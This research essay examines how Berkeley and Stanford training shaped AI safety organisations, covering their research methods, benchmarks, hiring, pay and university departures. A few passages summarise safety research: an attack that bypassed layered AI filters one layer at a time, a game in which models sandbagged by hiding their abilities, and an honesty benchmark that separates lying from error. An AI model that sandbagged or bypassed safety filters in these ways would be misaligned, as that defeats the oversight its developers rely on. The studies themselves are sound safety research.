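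That means turning a large worry into a "microcosm", a smaller problem that resembles the larger one but is easier to work on. They compare it to testing a racing bicycle in a wind tunnel. The tunnel leaves out much of a real race but is similar enough to be useful.

Hendrycks and Woodside suspect that safety research resembles computer vision, which many talented researchers treated as applied mathematics for years before trial and error with neural networks produced the big gains. They also note that new techniques regularly make old ones obsolete. Almost no language-processing methods from before 2018 are still relevant, but datasets and research communities have survived such changes. Someone worried about AI in 2009 could hardly have invented a safety technique that would work today, but could have helped train people who would now be professors.

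The historical argument is stronger evidence that theory can fail than that experiments will succeed. Object detectors did not have to work on the first try, but some safety problems may allow only one attempt. Hendrycks and Woodside do present their approach as a complement to other work.

Hendrycks and Woodside are frank about the weaknesses of peer review. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS sent a tenth of the submissions to two committees, and one committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. Random decisions would have produced 77.5%. Hendrycks and Woodside still recommend peer review because young researchers rarely hear blunt criticism from people they know, and because expecting such criticism makes them write better papers.

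The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* gives more practical advice. A benchmark should have a clear floor and ceiling, produce a single overall number, and need no human graders once it is finished. Current models should do badly on it, or researchers will assume there is nothing left to fix. The first paper should include a trivial baseline and a better method, to show that progress is possible.

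A benchmark also needs enough questions to detect a 1% improvement, which usually means at least a few thousand. The standard error of an accuracy score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. At 50% accuracy, 2,500 questions give a standard error of one percentage point, and halving it takes 10,000. Comparing two models on the same questions usually reduces the noise somewhat.

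Much of this advice is about persuading other people to use the benchmark. Hendrycks and Woodside warn that researchers may ignore a benchmark if its code is hard to run, even if it tests something very important. Doctoral students who need citations learn this quickly, and the lesson is also useful to an organization that wants to change what a whole field works on.

The posts also warn readers to consider researchers' incentives. People who are good at mathematics, for example, have a reason to believe that theory is important. By the same logic, Hendrycks had a reason to believe that benchmarks are important.

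### Steinhardt on choosing the next step

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Jacob Steinhardt (2018) treats research as a series of steps that might fail. People often begin with the easiest step and may learn only months later that another one is impossible, but starting with the hardest can also waste time. He recommends starting with whichever step provides the most information per unit of time.

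Suppose a project has two steps and is worthless unless both succeed. One takes 12 weeks and has a 60% chance of failing. The other takes one week and has a 20% chance of failing. Starting with the 12-week step takes an expected 12 + 0.4 × 1 = 12.4 weeks, because the second step is needed only if the first succeeds. Starting with the one-week step takes an expected 1 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.6 weeks. In general, the step with the higher chance of failure per week should come first.

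Steinhardt says he made little progress for more than a year before adopting this approach, and then finished a project every four months on average. This is one person's experience, and he acknowledges that he made other changes too. Giving up early also has some theoretical support. Smirnov, Tsetlin and Zorc (2026) analyzed projects in which every component must succeed and any might be impossible. Under their simplest assumptions, the best plan is to work on one component and abandon the project if that component isn't finished by a certain time.

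Similar advice is part of academic training at Stanford, where Steinhardt earned his doctorate. *Velocity*, a set of course slides, tells students to find the biggest risk in a project and reduce it quickly. The slides don't show that Steinhardt learned the idea at Stanford. FAR.AI's plan to explore many ideas quickly and expand the best ones follows much the same logic.

### When larger models behave differently

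This method relies on the assumption that researchers can learn something about the system they care about from a quick experiment. Steinhardt (2022) questions that assumption for future AI in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*. He borrows the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 argument that more of something can produce an entirely new kind of behavior. Steinhardt expects AI models to gain abilities that nobody designed, simply because developers make them larger.

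Hendrycks and Woodside note that researchers could not easily train the language model BERT to do addition, but they could train RoBERTa, a similar model that had learned from ten times as much data, to do it. If dangerous behavior can also appear when models learn from more data, a safety test on today's models might miss it.

In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) adds imagined cases to two more familiar guides, existing AI systems and human beings. He described himself as initially mostly on the side of engineers, though with more sympathy for philosophical arguments than most machine-learning researchers have. His essays bring him closer to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works through imagined failures, than his experimental research would suggest.

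### A count of recent publications

The best-known papers may not be typical, so the count below covers the 20 newest entries on each organization's own publication list, including essays and policy papers. An entry counts as a benchmark if its title, label or summary presents a new test or dataset for evaluating models. Reruns of old tests and general software don't count.

On the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research* page, 9 of the 20 entries from March 2024 to September 2026 are benchmarks, and another four are essays or strategy papers. In FAR.AI's *All Publications*, only 3 of the 20 entries from June 2025 to February 2026 are benchmarks, though FAR.AI applies its broader label, "Benchmarks & Evaluations", to 6 of the 20.

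FAR.AI files eight of its 20 entries under robustness and five under interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. In one robustness study, researchers attacked AI systems protected by several layers of filters. They broke one layer at a time and succeeded in 71% of catastrophic-risk scenarios where conventional attacks had never worked. The two organizations' lists reflect their founders' student work fairly well, since Hendrycks built tests and Adam Gleave looked for ways to make AI systems fail.

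Transluce's work is harder to count because much of it is software and investigations. None of the three recent works that 3Blue1Brown features is a new benchmark, though one uses Transluce's software to explain a disappointing score on someone else's benchmark. Three works are too few for a meaningful percentage.

CAIS still collaborates with academics, and at least 6 of its 20 entries have a university professor among the authors, including Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon. But the Berkeley professors who advised its founder, Hendrycks, now co-write a smaller share of the papers. Dawn Song, Steinhardt or both co-wrote 9 of the 14 papers on the list from before 2022, but only 2 of the newest 20, both with Song.

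Neither list includes publication venues, so neither shows what share of the work was peer-reviewed. Even a full count would understate the share for new papers, since many would still be awaiting a decision. CAIS says it publishes at top conferences and shares its resources (the Center for AI Safety's *Work overview*). Three of the 20 FAR.AI summaries mention a public release of code or data. The true number is probably higher, because short summaries often omit this.

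### Is training the cause?

Paul Christiano also trained at Berkeley but chose theoretical work at ARC, which counts against the claim that Berkeley produces experimenters. His doctorate was itself mathematical, however, so ARC still fits the claim that people keep using the methods they practiced as students.

Redwood Research and Apollo Research both run experiments on language models, though neither grew out of a Berkeley or Stanford research group. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had been a doctoral student in machine learning in Germany, so academic training may still have shaped its style. Redwood is better evidence that an organization can work this way without such training, because its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, came from software engineering and the theory group MIRI.

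In 2021, MATS focused on theory rather than what Oliver Zhang called "running actual experiments". By 2026, theory was one of seven tracks. The program's leaders had not retrained as machine-learning researchers in the meantime, and one of them, Ryan Kidd, has a doctorate in physics.

However, language models had also changed a great deal. The 2021 trial took place a year before ChatGPT, when students had few powerful models to study. Soon afterward, researchers could download a capable model and test an idea within days. This change also helps explain FAR.AI's choice of subjects. Its early publications include an attack on the Go program KataGo and a software library for learning from demonstrations, both close to Gleave's doctoral work on learning by trial and error. Most of its 20 newest publications are about language models. Transluce probably couldn't have built Docent earlier, because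 it needs a model that can read and summarize long transcripts.

Funders' preferences are a weaker explanation. Open Philanthropy paid for the theory trial at MATS and later for the largely experimental program, so it did not insist on experiments from the start. It may still have encouraged the shift toward experiments, since a grantmaker can probably judge a test result more easily than an unfinished theory. Employers' demand is a more likely influence on MATS, whose admissions formula for its empirical track gives more weight to machine-learning engineering than to mathematics.

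Researchers who already favor experiments may also be more likely to choose an experimental doctorate. Hendrycks had already co-written his first baseline paper when he arrived at Berkeley. He then chose to study deep learning, although most safety researchers were focused on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. Berkeley gave him collaborators and time to develop an approach he already favored. Academic training seems to have shaped how these founders test ideas more than which ideas they test, and usable language models probably did more than this training to move the wider field toward experiments.

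### Do measurable problems crowd out the hard ones?

Critics of this style worry that researchers will choose problems with results they can score and publish, and neglect the others. Some readers of the 2022 posts objected that Hendrycks and Woodside had reduced AI safety to finding good metrics for safe behavior. Others argued that important technical work can be hard to explain to conference reviewers who don't know the subject.

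In ARC's example of the stolen diamond, an honest system and one that tells people what they already believe could get the same score on every question people can grade. Researchers who worked only on benchmarks might therefore never notice the difference.

Even ordinary machine-learning benchmarks can mislead. *Are We Learning Yet?*, by Liao, Taori and colleagues, reviewed 107 survey papers from across the field and concluded that apparent advances often disappear under scrutiny or apply less widely than researchers had hoped. Two of the four authors were at Stanford and Berkeley, so academics at both universities have criticized the habits described here. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts much of the criticism of benchmarks but points out that they have driven progress, as the image collection ImageNet did in the 2010s.

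Hendrycks and Woodside agree that solving a benchmark doesn't solve the underlying problem, and recommend building new benchmarks to expose what the old one missed. They also argue that a safety method can be useful without being perfect. In their view, going from 99.9% to 99.99% safe would be very valuable, and researchers can do it only through repeated testing.

Researchers have made some difficult problems measurable. CAIS's MASK benchmark measures honesty separately from accuracy, which many earlier tests did not do. A model is lying if it contradicts its own belief under pressure, but only mistaken if it repeats a false belief. Larger models were more accurate on MASK but not more honest. An ordinary test of factual knowledge would have made them look better on both.

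FAR.AI used a game to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. One team prepared models that hid their abilities, and another tried to identify them. The first team knew which models were sandbagging, so the researchers could check the second team's answers. Methods that examined only a model's behavior, and simple methods that examined its internals, could not reliably tell sandbagging from real weakness. Extra training restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, which could make them look as if they were.

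Such experiments work when people can plant the secret themselves, but they are much less informative about a future system that hides something its developers don't know to look for. For systems like that, the critics still have a good case for work like ARC's.

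## Whom do they hire, and how much does academic training count?

Organizations that run many experiments need people who can write reliable code, and a doctorate isn't the only way to learn to do that. FAR.AI and Transluce both advertise research jobs that don't require one. CAIS hires more like a university lab, but it makes exceptions. All three want evidence that an applicant has already done good work. People without degrees can provide it, but they usually need to find someone to work with first.

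### Requirements and pay

In 2022 the Fund for Alignment Research, now FAR.AI, offered its contract engineers $50 to $100 an hour, or roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year full-time. They would work on every part of a project and co-author the resulting papers, according to FAR.AI's *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)* (2022). Co-authorship was valuable to programmers with no academic record, who might leave after a year with a publication.

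The table compares more recent job openings at FAR.AI (*Research Engineer*, *Research Scientist* and *Senior Research Engineer*), the Center for AI Safety (*Research Engineer/Scientist*) and Transluce (*Research Scientist/Research Engineer*).

| Job | Date | Yearly pay | Background wanted | Tests and trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI research engineer | March 2026 | $100,000–$190,000 | Software engineering or applied machine learning; no degree required | 72-minute programming test, two interviews, paid trial of up to a week |
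| FAR.AI research scientist | April 2026 | $120,000–$190,000 | Doctorate or several years of research | Same test, short call, two interviews, paid trial of one to two weeks |
| FAR.AI senior research engineer | June 2026 | $150,000–$250,000 | Software engineering and experience mentoring others; no degree required | Same as for scientists |
| CAIS research engineer or scientist | July 2026 | $140,000–$200,000 | Several papers at top conferences, or research at a leading AI lab; normally a doctoral student or researcher | None stated |
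| Transluce research scientist or engineer | 2026 | $250,000–$500,000 | Deep knowledge of an area of machine-learning research; no degree required | None stated |

FAR.AI's pay for ordinary engineers has barely changed in four years, before adjusting for inflation. But the jobs are more secure, because engineers in the United States are now employees instead of short-term contractors. FAR.AI encourages applications from good software engineers who are new to machine learning and from academics who have never worked in industry. Even for scientists, it lists a doctorate or research experience as something applicants "may have", and it says it is excited by unconventional backgrounds.

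CAIS puts more weight on an academic record. It prefers papers from peer-reviewed conferences such as NeurIPS, and gives less credit for workshop papers and usually for journal papers. This ranking is normal in machine learning, though most other sciences give journals more prestige. CAIS may consider exceptional candidates with strong publications "regardless of degree level", but most people who publish several conference papers have had a supervisor and access to computing power, usually through a university or a company.

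CAIS is also looking for people whose research resembles that of its founder, Dan Hendrycks. It lists adversarial robustness, calibration and benchmarking as relevant experience, all close to what he studied as a student, and says that people with mainly theoretical backgrounds are generally a poor fit. As research director, Hendrycks chooses the projects. New staff have considerable freedom in how they carry out a project but less in choosing its topic.

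Transluce pays much more. Its minimum of $250,000 is the most that FAR.AI normally offers a senior engineer and the top of the range in the Center for AI Safety's *Senior Research Scientist* listing. One reason is competition for staff. In its appeal for donations, *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, Transluce says it regularly competes with top AI companies for staff and wins. It also wants people to work together in San Francisco, while FAR.AI hires remotely in most countries.

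Transluce says in *Our Purpose* that it welcomes "exceptional people from all backgrounds" but especially wants people with a strong record in AI research and experience deploying products at scale. According to *Research Engineer*, an engineer on its interpretability team should already have trained language models, designed new architectures and built evaluations, and would help run the lab's methods on models with up to a trillion parameters. Few university labs can give students practice at that scale, so a few years at an AI company may be better preparation for this job than a doctorate.

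### Tests and work trials

FAR.AI's programming test comes more from the software industry than from academia. Chris MacLeod, a contractor who worked mainly on FAR.AI's technical recruiting, also came more from industry. According to FAR.AI's page *Chris MacLeod*, he had previously designed interviews and assessments at Triplebyte, a company that tested programmers for employers.

A timed test lets an unknown applicant compete with one who has famous advisers. FAR.AI also tells prospective engineers not to email their résumés, because doing so "won't have any impact on our decision". But 72 minutes of programming can't show much about whether someone chooses good research questions or notices a flaw in an experiment. The paid trial tests this better, because the applicant works for days and the staff can see how they deal with problems.

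Trials take time from both FAR.AI and the applicant. FAR.AI can offer only a limited number because staff have to supervise each applicant. A two-week trial is easier for a student or someone between jobs than for an applicant with a full-time job, who may have to use most of a year's vacation. FAR.AI may arrange another kind of assessment for people who can't do a trial. By August 2026 it had shortened the trial for scientists to a week at most, according to a newer version of *Research Scientist*.

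CAIS pays a $1,500 bonus to anyone who refers a successful candidate, once the new employee has stayed for 90 days. Many companies do the same, and the bonus is only about 1% of the lowest salary on offer. Still, it encourages people to recommend researchers they know, which doesn't help applicants without contacts.

### Who works there

On 28 July 2026, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* listed 20 technical staff. So FAR.AI was probably behind on its plan to double its research team, especially since the 20 included a project manager and a policy researcher.

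This count uses biographies of six of the 20, leaving 14 unclassified. Three of the six have a doctorate or are working toward one. Chris Cundy, who led the study of lie detectors, earned his at Stanford, according to *Chris Cundy*. Lars Yencken has one in computational linguistics from the University of Melbourne, according to *Lars Yencken*, and later ran engineering at the statistics website Our World in Data. Pelrine, who beat a leading Go program by hand, describes himself on his website as a doctoral candidate at McGill University in Montreal.

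The other three list no doctorate:

- Mohammad Taufeeque has a bachelor's degree from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay (*Mohammad Taufeeque*).
- Tom Tseng has a master's from MIT and used to be a software engineer (*Tom Tseng*).
- Grace Cheong has a master's from Columbia and previously tested AI systems for weaknesses at another company (*Grace Cheong*).

Six people are too few for a useful percentage, and they aren't a random sample. Depending on the other 14, between 15% and 85% of FAR.AI's technical staff could hold or be pursuing a doctorate. Of the six, only Cundy studied at Berkeley or Stanford, so the share from those two universities could be between 5% and 75%.

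Tseng, an engineer without a doctorate, was first author on FAR.AI's study of defenses for the Go program KataGo, so people can lead research there without one. A Berkeley doctorate doesn't always mean training in machine learning. Jason Koeller, who was not on the July list, leads a FAR.AI team that uses models' internal activity to improve safety. His Berkeley doctorate is in theoretical physics, and he co-founded a battery company before moving into AI safety, according to *Jason Koeller*.

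A count is even less informative for the other two organizations. In November 2025 the Center for AI Safety named only Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang on its About page, so the research team below the director remains unclassified.

Transluce had about 20 employees in 2026, and this count includes biographies for three of them. The founders, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, have doctorates from Stanford and MIT respectively. Neil Chowdhury, part of the founding team, had worked on safety at OpenAI, but MATS's *Neil Chowdhury* gives no degree, so he and about 17 colleagues remain unclassified. Transluce told donors that its technical staff included former startup founders, Google DeepMind scientists and gold medalists from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It presumably chose its most impressive examples, but neither founding a startup nor winning an Olympiad medal requires a doctorate.

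### What employers told MATS

MATS has twice interviewed employers about the people they want. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues reported on 31 interviews from the winter and spring of that year, each lasting between half an hour and two hours, with researchers, leaders of organizations, funders and policy experts. They promised everyone anonymity and reported a general view without attributing opinions to anyone, so readers can't tell how many employers held each opinion.

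They sorted safety researchers into three types.

| Type | Main work | Examples | How employers recognize one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Starts research agendas by linking theory to experiments | Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris | Long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks |
| Iterator | Runs experiments quickly and uses the results to choose the next ones | Ethan Perez, Dan Hendrycks | Papers, published code and timed programming tests |
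| Amplifier | Manages people and projects, and communicates the work | Most staff of programs such as MATS | Management experience |

These categories are loose. Hendrycks counts as an iterator, yet at CAIS he sets the agenda and picks neglected problems for others to work on, which is closer to a connector's job. Yams and colleagues acknowledge that experienced researchers are often hard to classify.

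In 2024 most employers wanted iterators. AI companies had long lists of experiments that nobody had time to run. Small nonprofits wanted iterators too, because they had typically grown around a founder's ideas and needed people to test them. Few wanted another connector, unless it was an experienced researcher with a record of influential ideas. CAIS's description of its research jobs fits this pattern.

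Organizations began to need amplifiers, who mainly manage other people, when they reached around 20 full-time staff. Transluce reached that size in 2026 and planned to have more than 40 people within a year. In September it advertised for its first employee to work entirely on hiring and managing staff, at $150,000 to $200,000 a year (Transluce's *People Operations Manager*). It had also been looking for a vice president of engineering. Academic training matters least for management, since people usually learn it on the job, and many managers can move into AI safety with little experience of the field.

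University labs also wanted iterators but valued connectors more than companies or small nonprofits did. They particularly liked research that related today's language models to older ideas in AI. Safety organizations cared more about solving problems in current models, so an employer might have little use for parts of a student's broad academic education.

In late 2025 John Teichman did 23 more interviews for MATS, with hiring managers, research leads and funders. The main shortage was senior researchers with time to supervise. An organization can have enough money for five junior staff but nobody to guide them, so it looks for people who can work almost independently from the start. A bad hire would take up supervision time that a better one could have used.

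That makes employers cautious about whom they trust. Teichman found that the most important evidence was experience working with a candidate or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. This showed someone's ability much better than credentials, interviews or even publications. Recommendations from professors generally counted for little because, as one comment in the report put it, every professor calls their students brilliant. Employers gave much more weight to an evaluation from a known safety researcher whose standards they understood.

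MATS has an interest in fellowships looking useful, because donors fund the program and the 2025 report ends with a request for donations. It doesn't sell placements, though, and it pays its fellows. A fellowship gives candidates several months of work with the kind of person whose recommendation employers trust. MATS also chose which organizations to interview based on its own knowledge of the field, so it may have spoken mostly to employers who already hire through the same circles. It describes the report as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many interviewees agreed about references.

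Employers also criticized MATS, saying that three months is often too short to tell whether a fellow can work independently or only does well under close supervision. Some preferred four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. These criticisms make it less likely that Teichman reported only what suited the program. His conclusion about references is also plausible because it follows from a shortage of supervisors, a problem many growing organizations would recognize.

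### An open field or a small network?

These employers appear to be open to people without advanced degrees. FAR.AI doesn't require one for its engineering jobs, unknown programmers get a chance through its test, and Tseng, who has a master's, has led a major study there. Removing the degree requirement also helps people who can't afford five or six years on a doctorate, or who discovered AI safety after starting a career.

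But dropping one requirement doesn't make hiring open if employers rely on another that is just as hard to meet, such as a recommendation from a trusted colleague. A candidate can't get one without first working with that colleague. Yams and colleagues noted that safety experts have little time and tend to work in communities with restricted access. People who live near those experts, share an office with them or studied under their friends have a better chance of meeting them.

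The biographies contain several such links. Cundy and Adam Gleave had both worked at CHAI. MacLeod worked for Redwood Research and METR as well as FAR.AI. Koeller had been a research fellow at Anthropic. Chowdhury and Schwettmann mentor MATS fellows and can see their work before anyone applies for a job. None of this shows that the organizations hired someone weaker because of a connection. In a small field, experienced people have often worked in the same places, and a former colleague may be the best candidate.

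Universities also rely heavily on personal recommendations when they admit doctoral students or appoint professors, but safety nonprofits trust different recommenders. A good letter from a professor who is unknown in AI safety may help someone get into a doctoral program but be of little help at a safety nonprofit. A MATS mentor's recommendation may help more at the nonprofit than in doctoral admissions. Fellowships therefore let some outsiders into the network, though MATS rejects most applicants.

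CAIS's preference for publications is in one way more open than relying on references. Conference reviewers usually don't know who wrote a paper, so a good one can bring an unknown researcher to an employer's attention. But publishing several papers is difficult without the support of a university or company, so it may be easier for little-known academics to get hired at CAIS than for people outside academia.

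Personal connections matter most for jobs that involve choosing research directions. Employers can test whether an engineer writes good code, but they use weeks of conversation to judge whether someone can choose good research directions, and few strangers get that much time. Engineering jobs at FAR.AI seem fairly open to people without connections, while senior research jobs probably depend more on who the applicant knows. A better test would be the share of each organization's recent hires who had never worked with anyone on its staff, or with anyone its staff knew well.

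Two of Teichman's proposals would make references fairer. Mentors could fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's judgment, speed, communication and independence, so employers could compare people they had never met. Four-week trials would let more applicants show employers directly what they can do. The standard evaluations would help less if employers kept trusting only the mentors they already knew.

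Automation may have the opposite effect. Employers told Teichman that senior engineers get more out of AI coding tools than junior ones, who often accept badly designed code that someone later has to rewrite. They expected to need fewer junior staff for technical work within two to five years, and most of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up. But if these forecasts are right, the jobs most open to people without degrees will become scarcer, and more hiring will depend on the kind of judgment that employers now assess through people they know.

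## How many faculty and students have Berkeley and Stanford lost to them?

None of the people described here gave up a professorship at Berkeley or Stanford to join CAIS, FAR.AI, Transluce or MATS, and none clearly abandoned a degree at either university. Four people who earned doctorates at the two universities and might have become academics founded or joined one of these organizations instead. The true number is probably higher, because many staff members' backgrounds aren't public, but it is still small compared with the number of graduates who go to companies.

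### What counts as a loss

A university loses someone to one of these organizations when a professor resigns or takes leave to work for it, a student drops out to join it, or a graduate who would otherwise have taken an academic post joins it. A professor who keeps the post and runs a nonprofit on the side is not a loss, although the university may get less of that professor's time.

Graduates are the hardest to classify, because whether a university lost them depends on whether they would otherwise have become academics, and where. Departments seldom hire their own new doctoral graduates as professors, so if Dan Hendrycks had chosen an academic career, he would probably have started it somewhere other than Berkeley. Academia may therefore have lost a professor who would have worked at another university.

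### The founders and early staff

| Person | University background | Later work | Loss to Berkeley or Stanford? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | Berkeley doctorate | CAIS | Possibly, as a future academic |
| Adam Gleave | Berkeley doctorate | FAR.AI | Possibly, as a future academic |
| Scott Emmons | Berkeley doctorate | FAR.AI, then Google DeepMind | Possibly, as a future academic |
| Chris Cundy | Stanford doctorate | FAR.AI | Possibly, as a future academic |
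| Jacob Steinhardt | Berkeley associate professor | Transluce | No, he has both jobs |
| Sarah Schwettmann | MIT doctorate and research post | Transluce | No |
| Oliver Zhang | Worked on SERI programs, degree not stated | CAIS | Unclear |
| Christian Smith | Studied at Stanford | MATS | Unclear |
| Jason Koeller | Berkeley doctorate in physics | Battery company, then FAR.AI | No, he had already left academia |
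| Paul Christiano | Berkeley doctorate | OpenAI, then ARC | No, he had already left academia |
| Andrew Critch | Berkeley doctorate | BERI, and research at CHAI | No, he worked at Berkeley |

Gleave and Emmons were still doctoral candidates at Berkeley when the Fund for Alignment Research was announced in 2022. They helped run the nonprofit before they graduated, but both finished their doctorates, so Berkeley lost neither of them as a student.

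Zhang and Smith are harder to classify. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lists Zhang as a co-founder but doesn't give a degree. If he was a Stanford student who left early, he would be the only student loss in the table. Smith may have graduated before he began working on MATS. The clearest example of an interrupted degree is Thomas Woodside, who was on leave from Yale when he became CAIS's first employee.

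Other universities may also have lost people to these organizations. Hendrycks's collaborators Steven Basart and Mantas Mazeika came to CAIS from the University of Chicago and the University of Illinois. If any university lost a researcher to Transluce, it was more likely MIT, where Schwettmann worked, than Berkeley.

The table leaves out most employees, including 14 of FAR.AI's 20 technical staff, about 17 people at Transluce, and the CAIS research team below Hendrycks. Some of these unclassified employees probably have Berkeley or Stanford doctorates.

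### Professors who went to companies

Three of the four founders of Virtue AI, the security company, were professors at Berkeley or Stanford, and they founded it without resigning. In June 2026, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford joined Meta to test and improve its AI safety measures, according to *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), which made the question of leave more pressing.

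People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* reports that Song was to answer to the executive Nat Friedman, and Koyejo to the head of Meta's fundamental research lab. These reporting lines suggest that both were to do more than give occasional advice. If the universities did lose them, though, it was to Meta, and perhaps only briefly, since Meta let the group go in October.

Frontier labs have also hired faculty. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist who advised doctoral students at CHAI, began leading AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in 2024. Like Steinhardt, she kept her professorship, but her second employer builds frontier models.

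张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* relays a July 2026 report by the technology site The Information on professors who had joined AI companies that year. It names Koyejo, who might keep teaching or go on full leave, and three professors from other universities. The list is incomplete, since it omits Song, who joined Meta in the same group. Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, said departures had risen sharply that year. He expected most colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay in industry.

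Professors disagree about whether joint appointments with companies have become less common. In Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), Anasse Bari of New York University said they had, while other professors saw no change. If they have, universities would lose more when professors move to companies, because a professor who has to choose between the two jobs can't keep supervising students part-time.

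### Where new doctorates go

The Computing Research Association (CRA) surveys North American computing departments each year about what their new doctoral graduates do next. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses CRA's figures for AI specialists in the United States and Canada. The table combines these with CRA's newer results for all US computing doctorates. The percentages cover only graduates who went into industry, academia or government.

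| New doctorates | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, US and Canada, 2022 | 280 (77%) | 79 (22%) | 3 (1%) |
| AI, US and Canada, 2024 | 288 (65%) | 145 (33%) | 9 (2%) |
| All computing, US, 2025 | 935 (64%) | 488 (33%) | 44 (3%) |

Including AI graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else, industry's share in 2024 was about 63% and academia's about 32%.

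Stanford HAI argues that these figures challenge the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. It says all the growth in AI doctorates between 2022 and 2024 went to academia. By its own counts, 66 of the 80 additional graduates did, which still supports its general point.

Gonzalez could also be right, because the AI Index tracks what new graduates do, while he was describing established professors. A university could hire more young researchers while losing some of its best-known faculty.

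The shift toward academia may also have been temporary. Among the 63 departments that reported consistently to CRA, the share of US computing doctorates entering academia reached 40.1% in 2024 but fell to 33.1% a year later, while industry's share rose from 54.8% to 61.4%. These figures cover all of computing, so the trend among AI specialists could have been different.

The share who went into industry is also uncertain because CRA had no employment information for 578 of the 2,093 US computing doctorates in 2025. Of the whole group, about 45% went into industry if none of those 578 people did, and 72% if all of them did.

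These figures don't show how many graduates join AI safety nonprofits, because CRA's results have no separate category for nonprofits. A department might report a graduate who joined FAR.AI as working in industry or as "other".

### How large is the loss?

The base rates give a rough way to estimate how many of the four possible losses would have taken academic jobs. If each had the average chance of about 32%, the expected number is

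4 × 0.32 ≈ 1.3

The founders had stronger research records than the average graduate. Hendrycks had already made benchmarks used by researchers around the world, and Gleave had published influential work on attacking AI systems. If each of the four had an 80% chance of an academic job, the expected loss would be about three people. This counts temporary postdoctoral jobs as academic posts, so the number of professors lost would be lower.

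The same method gives an upper estimate for the unclassified staff. If all 31 of those at FAR.AI and Transluce had doctorates from Berkeley or Stanford, which is extremely unlikely, about ten would otherwise have gone into academia at the average rate. Adding the missing CAIS researchers would still leave the total in the tens at most.

According to Stanford HAI, Berkeley awarded 103 doctorates in AI software fields in 2024, and Stanford awarded 95. Four graduates over several years are a tiny share of that number. But these fields include computer programming and applied mathematics, and most of the graduates have nothing to do with AI safety.

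The safety groups are much smaller. Koyejo's lab at Stanford lists 16 doctoral students and six postdoctoral researchers, and the Stanford Center for AI Safety has three directors. At Berkeley, the main groups are Stuart Russell's CHAI and Steinhardt's lab. Adding up everyone on their websites would count some people twice, since Steinhardt is also a CHAI affiliate, and would include students whose work has little to do with safety.

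Suppose the two universities together had 100 doctoral students working on safety and each took five years to finish. About 80 would graduate over four years, and four possible losses would be 5% of them. That share would be noticeable in a small field, but far below the share of AI graduates who usually go into industry.

### Would they have stayed?

The possible losses in the table are all graduates, partly because new graduates have no permanent post to keep. Steinhardt, a tenured professor, could start Transluce and keep his professorship. When Hendrycks and Gleave graduated, they could look for an academic job, join a company or start an organization of their own.

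Some of the four would probably have joined companies otherwise, as Emmons later did. Hendrycks had decided to work on AI safety before he reached Berkeley, so his doctorate may have been a way into the field rather than the start of an academic career. There is therefore reason to doubt that all four would have stayed in universities, though any of them might still have become a professor.

Higher pay makes companies attractive to AI researchers. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a study of their careers, finds that those who moved permanently from academia to industry earned 63% more than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. Such moves increased mainly because more young researchers joined large, long-established firms and more researchers went into information and professional services.

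With a 63% premium, a researcher who would earn $150,000 after changing universities would earn about $245,000 in industry. FAR.AI's salary range for research scientists ends at $190,000, while Transluce's starts at $250,000. Money is therefore a plausible reason to choose Transluce over a university, but a researcher who mainly wanted a higher salary would probably not choose FAR.AI.

FAR.AI offers engineers $100,000 to $190,000. A university lab usually relies on doctoral students to build and run experiments, and pays them much smaller stipends. Students also need to publish work they can put in a thesis, whereas an engineer can spend months making software reliable for other people.

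A nonprofit can also hire people for a particular project more quickly than a professor can. Professors generally admit doctoral students once a year, and a doctorate takes about five or six years. In its early days, FAR.AI used short-term contracts to add an engineer when a project needed one. A professor can get some of this flexibility through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) without leaving the university.

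### Computing and advocacy

Computing power is a stronger reason to leave a university for a company than for a nonprofit. Gonzalez said it would be very hard to give up industry's resources and return to research with graduate students who had little equipment. A safety nonprofit can't match a frontier lab's computing power either, though it can concentrate its spending on a few experiments.

MATS gives each fellow about $18,000 for computing over ten weeks. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has given $60 million in research grants and has a network of more than 400 scholars, according to SV Daily's *Stanford Merging AI and Data Science Institute* (2026). Divided equally, those grants come to at most $150,000 per scholar since the institute opened in 2019, or a little over $20,000 a year for research of every kind.

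This comparison makes Stanford look poorer than it is. HAI grants are only one source of research money, and many of its scholars don't need large computers. HAI is also gaining Marlowe, Stanford Data Science's high-performance computing cluster, under a merger announced in 2026. A professor with substantial grants may have far more computing than a MATS fellow, though a first-year doctoral student may have less.

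Researchers can sometimes use a nonprofit's computers or collaborate with it without leaving their posts. CAIS says its cluster supports about 20 research labs, and FAR.AI lists five professors and two doctoral candidates at other institutions as collaborators.

Greater freedom to lobby could matter for CAIS, but much less for FAR.AI or Transluce. CAIS's lobbying arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047 and campaigned for it, which a university research group would find difficult to do. Professors can still speak for themselves, as Lawrence Lessig and Fei-Fei Li did about that bill.

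CAIS is outside the university but still faces limits on how much it can lobby, so its leaders set up the separate Action Fund. The freedom to lobby therefore explains that fund better than it explains Hendrycks's decision not to seek an academic job.

### Federal cuts
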